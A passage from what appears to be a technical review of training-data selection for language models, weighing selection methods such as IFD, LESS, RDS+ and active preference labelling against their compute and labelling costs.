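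The method selects the pairs with the smallest signed gaps, so given gaps of −3, 0.1 and 4, it takes −3 first, a pair on which the scoring model confidently disagrees with the label. This doesn't match the paper's justification for the rule, which is that pairs with a gap near zero are the most uncertain and have the highest label entropy. If the model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, every selected pair will be one of these disagreements. The method then finds the confidently wrong cases that Muldrew and colleagues were looking for, along with any pairs whose labels are wrong.

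On a set of human preferences from Anthropic, a reward model trained on the selected 10% scored 0.705 on RewardBench, compared with 0.680 for a random 10% and 0.711 for the full set. On four other datasets, reward models trained on selected pairs scored an average of 2.5 points higher on RewardBench than those trained on random pairs. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama was tuned with DPO on those datasets, selection raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by an average of 1.1 points over random selection, although the paper does not report the spread between training runs. The method does not reduce the amount of annotation needed, because it requires a label for every pair before it can choose.

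The same experiments tested ZIP, the compression method. It improved the reward models by an average of 1.8 points over random selection, with gains on all four datasets. For the chat models, its average length-controlled win rate was nearly the same as random selection's, with gains on two datasets and losses on the other two.

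## Does selection repay its own cost?

Choosing a random subset requires no model runs, while most of the scores require at least one run of a language model over the whole pool. The comparisons so far give each method the same number of examples or labels and ignore the compute used for scoring. If the aim is to save compute, a fairer comparison gives each method the same total compute, so the random baseline can train on more examples instead of scoring the pool. By that standard, selecting a small subset to train one 7-billion-parameter model is rarely worthwhile. It can be worthwhile when the scoring model is much smaller than the trained one, when many training runs share the same scores, or when people write the labels.

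### Counting the operations

Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N arithmetic operations per token: 2N for the forward pass, which computes the predictions, and 4N for the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Scoring needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N.

Suppose a developer scores a pool of 1 million examples once, then trains the same model for three passes on the best 50,000. If all examples have the same length, the costs per token of that length are

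scoring: 2N × 1,000,000 = 2,000,000N

training: 6N × 3 × 50,000 = 900,000N

Scoring costs 2.2 times as much as training. For the same total, the developer could have trained for three passes on 161,000 random examples.

Some scores take more compute than this. IFD runs the model twice on each response, so scoring could take up to 4.4 times as much compute as training. LESS computes gradients over the whole pool at three stages of a short training run. This takes 18N FLOPs per token in the pool, for a total of 20 times the compute used for training. InstructDiff first tunes its calibration model on a tenth of the pool, here 100,000 examples, which is twice the final budget.

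If the scoring model has n parameters, the pool has P examples, and training makes E passes over D examples, one forward pass over the pool costs

nP / (3NED)

times as much as the training. Selection therefore looks worst when the pool is large and the budget small, as in most of the experiments in this field.

### Measured times and prices

Diddee and Ippolito calculated the cost of selection on eight rented graphics cards, at about $8 an hour for all eight. AlpaGasus instead uses ratings from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI charges for.

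| Pool | IFD | DEITA | AlpaGasus | Training on the full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 52,000 | $111.15 | $33.80 | $12.66 | $15.60 |
| Dolly, 15,000 | $32.07 | $9.98 | $3.70 | $5.20 |
| FLAN, 88,000 | $188.20 | $57.20 | $21.46 | $28.60 |
| Evol, 196,000 | $427.00 | $130.00 | $50.00 | $216.00 |

For each of the four pools, selecting data with IFD costs more than training on the full pool, and for Alpaca it costs seven times as much. Selecting with AlpaGasus always costs less than full training, but training on the selected data adds to the bill. On Alpaca, training on 10,000 selected examples would add about $3, bringing the total to nearly the cost of full training. Trying all three methods on Alpaca to see which works best would cost $158 before any training.

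These times depend on the code as much as on the methods. Based on the operation count, IFD scoring on Alpaca should take at most 22% as long as a three-pass training run on the full pool, so the measured figure is about 30 times too high. Li and colleagues, who developed IFD, report 161 minutes for scoring Alpaca with Llama 2 7B, while Diddee and Ippolito report 855 minutes for the whole selection with the older LLaMA 7B. For DEITA, Diddee and Ippolito cut the scoring time from 120 minutes per 1,000 examples to 2 by switching to vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently. A better implementation of IFD would probably be much faster too.

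On pools of around a million examples, some methods are too slow to be practical, however they are implemented. Xia and colleagues needed about a week to select 50,000 examples with ZIP, which uses no GPUs but needs 500 rounds of greedy search to select that many. DiverseEvol took 5 to 7 days on eight A100 GPUs, or roughly 1,000 GPU-hours. The researchers gave up on NUGGETS, which would have taken more than 2,000 hours on 40 A100s.

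Chen and colleagues report that MIG's selection step on Tülu 3 takes less than a hundredth of the time of methods that compare embeddings. But this does not include tagging and quality scoring, which both require running models over the whole pool first. If these two steps took as much compute as running a model the size of the one being trained over the pool twice, preparing the 939,000 examples would take about four times as much compute as training on the selected 50,000. With the same total compute, a random baseline could train on about 260,000 examples.

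Chen and colleagues did not test a random subset of that size. With Llama, MIG beat even the full mix overall, so a larger random subset would probably not match MIG. But the full mix beat MIG on the automatically scored benchmarks, so a larger random subset might also beat MIG there.

### Equal compute instead of equal data

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, made this comparison directly. They trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on between 2.5% and 100% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples. For each target benchmark, they compared random selection with four methods:

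- *BM25* ranks examples by the words they share with sample questions from the benchmark.
- *Embed* does the same with the similarity between embeddings from a small model.
- *PPL* ranks by perplexity, taking the middle of the distribution for MMLU and the top for BBH.
- *LESS* compares gradients.

The table shows how much compute selection takes when PPL and LESS use Llama 2 7B for scoring. The last column compares this with the compute needed to train Llama 2 7B for one pass over the full pool.

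| Method | Operations | Share of one full training pass |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 10⁸ | Almost 0 |
| Embed | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1% |
| PPL | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 34% |
| LESS | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 184% |

LESS did best when the number of training examples was held equal, and PPL came second. When total compute was held equal instead, BM25 and Embed did better than PPL and LESS for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, because the extra accuracy from PPL and LESS did not make up for the compute they used to select data. PPL and LESS did better only for the 70-billion-parameter model, with the 7-billion-parameter model still used for scoring, and only once the budget exceeded 5% of the data.

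To estimate where the balance shifts, Yin and Rush fitted a curve to each method's results:

performance = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) × [1 − exp(−λ C / C_full)]

P₀ is the performance before training and P_max is the best that training can achieve. C is the compute used for selection and training together, C_full is the compute needed to train on all the data, and λ measures how quickly performance improves with compute under a given method. Extrapolation from the smaller models suggests that perplexity-based selection is worth its compute when the trained model is about 5 times larger than the scoring model, and gradient-based selection (LESS) when it is about 10 times larger. At those ratios, selection uses about 7% of the compute of a full training pass for perplexity and 17 to 18% for LESS.

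The ratios are rough guides. Taken literally, the formula predicts a gain before any training has happened, because C includes the compute used for selection. Fitting P₀ separately for each method may absorb some of this error. The formula also assumes that every method reaches the same best performance with the full pool, but subsets sometimes beat it. The 70-billion-parameter runs support the ratio of 10 for gradients, but none of the runs tested a ratio near 5.

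Yin and Rush trained for only one pass. Two or three passes would use more compute for training but no more for scoring, so selection might be worth its compute at smaller ratios. But no ratio makes selection worthwhile if it yields worse examples than random choice, as selection by perplexity did in Ivison and colleagues' much larger pool.

*Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, also concludes from this work that, in general, compute-intensive selection makes sense only when enough later training benefits from it.

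### When RDS+ breaks even

Ivison and colleagues repeated the equal-compute comparison on their pool of 5.8 million examples, with two passes of training. One forward pass over this pool takes as much compute as training on an extra 970,000 examples. Selecting 10,000 examples therefore takes 97 times as much compute as training on them, while selecting 2.5 million adds less than 40% to the training compute.

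The measured times show the same imbalance. Computing embeddings for the 4.8 million examples in the unfiltered Tülu 3 pool took 87 hours of H100 time, while training on 10,000 examples took half an hour on a single H100. Training on 2.5 million examples took 62 hours on eight H100s.

In the reported experiments, RDS+ was worth its compute only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more. At 326,000, it nearly matched training on the full pool with about 22% of the compute, by the operation count. The paper's printed compute formula seems to count the pass over the pool twice, which would raise the figure to 39%. If the comparison used that formula, RDS+ may become worthwhile at a smaller budget than reported.

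The break-even point also depends on the quality of the queries. With queries from WildChat, RDS+ barely beat balanced random selection, a gain that hardly justifies a pass over 5.8 million examples.

### Smaller scorers and shared scores

The most direct way to reduce the compute used for selection is to score the data with a smaller model. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues scored Alpaca with GPT-2 in 8 minutes, about a twentieth of the time it took with Llama 2 7B. They also note that GPT-2 runs on an ordinary graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

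The cheaper scores select worse data. Li and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection and had GPT-4 compare it with the same model tuned on all of Alpaca. A score of 1 means a tie with the full dataset:

| Selection | 5% of Alpaca | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| IFD, scored by GPT-2 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| IFD, scored by Llama 2 7B | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| Perplexity, scored by GPT-2 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

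On average, selecting data by GPT-2's IFD scores keeps about half of the larger scorer's lead over random selection. That is a good result for a twentieth of the time, although GPT-4's verdicts may partly reflect IFD's tendency to select long responses. Perplexity from the same small model is just as quick to compute, but selecting by it does far worse than random selection.

RDS+ seems to lose less when the scorer is small. When Ivison and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to select data for Llama 3.1 70B, the trained model averaged 82.7, compared with 83.2 for the best of the eight selectors. Scoring about 280 examples with the Qwen model takes as much compute as training the Llama model on one example for two passes. The embedding model GTR is even smaller, at about 220 million parameters, and similarity selection with it beat random selection in the 5.8-million-example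 pool.

Developers can also spread the compute used for scoring over several training runs. If ten runs shared the scores in the first example, scoring would add only 22% to the compute for each. Yin and Rush tested this with LESS, which can reuse its stored gradients for any number of target tasks. With Llama 2 7B on MMLU, LESS matched the best performance for the same compute when 10 tasks shared the gradients, and exceeded it when 20 did. With the 13-billion-parameter model, it needed 5 tasks to match the best performance and 10 to exceed it on MMLU, and only 2 and 5 on IFEval.

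Sharing selection scores works best when they do not depend on the model being trained. A ZIP or MIG subset can serve any number of models, and anyone who uses a published subset can skip the selection step. InstructDiff selects very different data for Llama and Qwen models, so switching model families probably means scoring the pool again. In active preference tuning, each round changes the model that produces the scores, so the earlier scores are out of date.

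### The price of a label

In Oh and colleagues' experiments, a cycle of choosing, labelling and training took 180.93 seconds with active selection, 20.2 times as long as the 8.95 seconds with random selection. They attribute the difference to the extra computation of generating and scoring candidates. Their settings imply 64 labels per cycle and about 156 cycles per run, so a run would take nearly 8 hours with active selection and 23 minutes with random selection.

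Whether that is expensive depends on who writes the labels. The extra time comes to about 2.7 seconds of an H200 graphics card per label. If the card rents for $4 an hour, that is 0.3 cents. Suppose that active selection needs a fraction s fewer labels to reach the same result. The extra computing then pays for itself if the price of a label is more than

0.3 cents × (1 − s) / s

If selection saves a third of the labels, it repays its cost when a label costs more than 0.6 cents. If it saves only a tenth, the threshold is 2.7 cents. At the prices in the TikTok study, a human label costs far more than either threshold and a GPT-5.2 label costs less than either. Preference labels would cost more, whether they came from humans or GPT-5.2.

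The economic case for active selection is therefore strongest for human labelling, where even a modest saving in labels would cover the cost of computing many times over. However expensive labels are, selection is worthwhile only if it reduces the number needed. Oh and colleagues used models instead of human labellers because human annotation is expensive, and with the GPT-5 judges, random selection produced the higher win rates.
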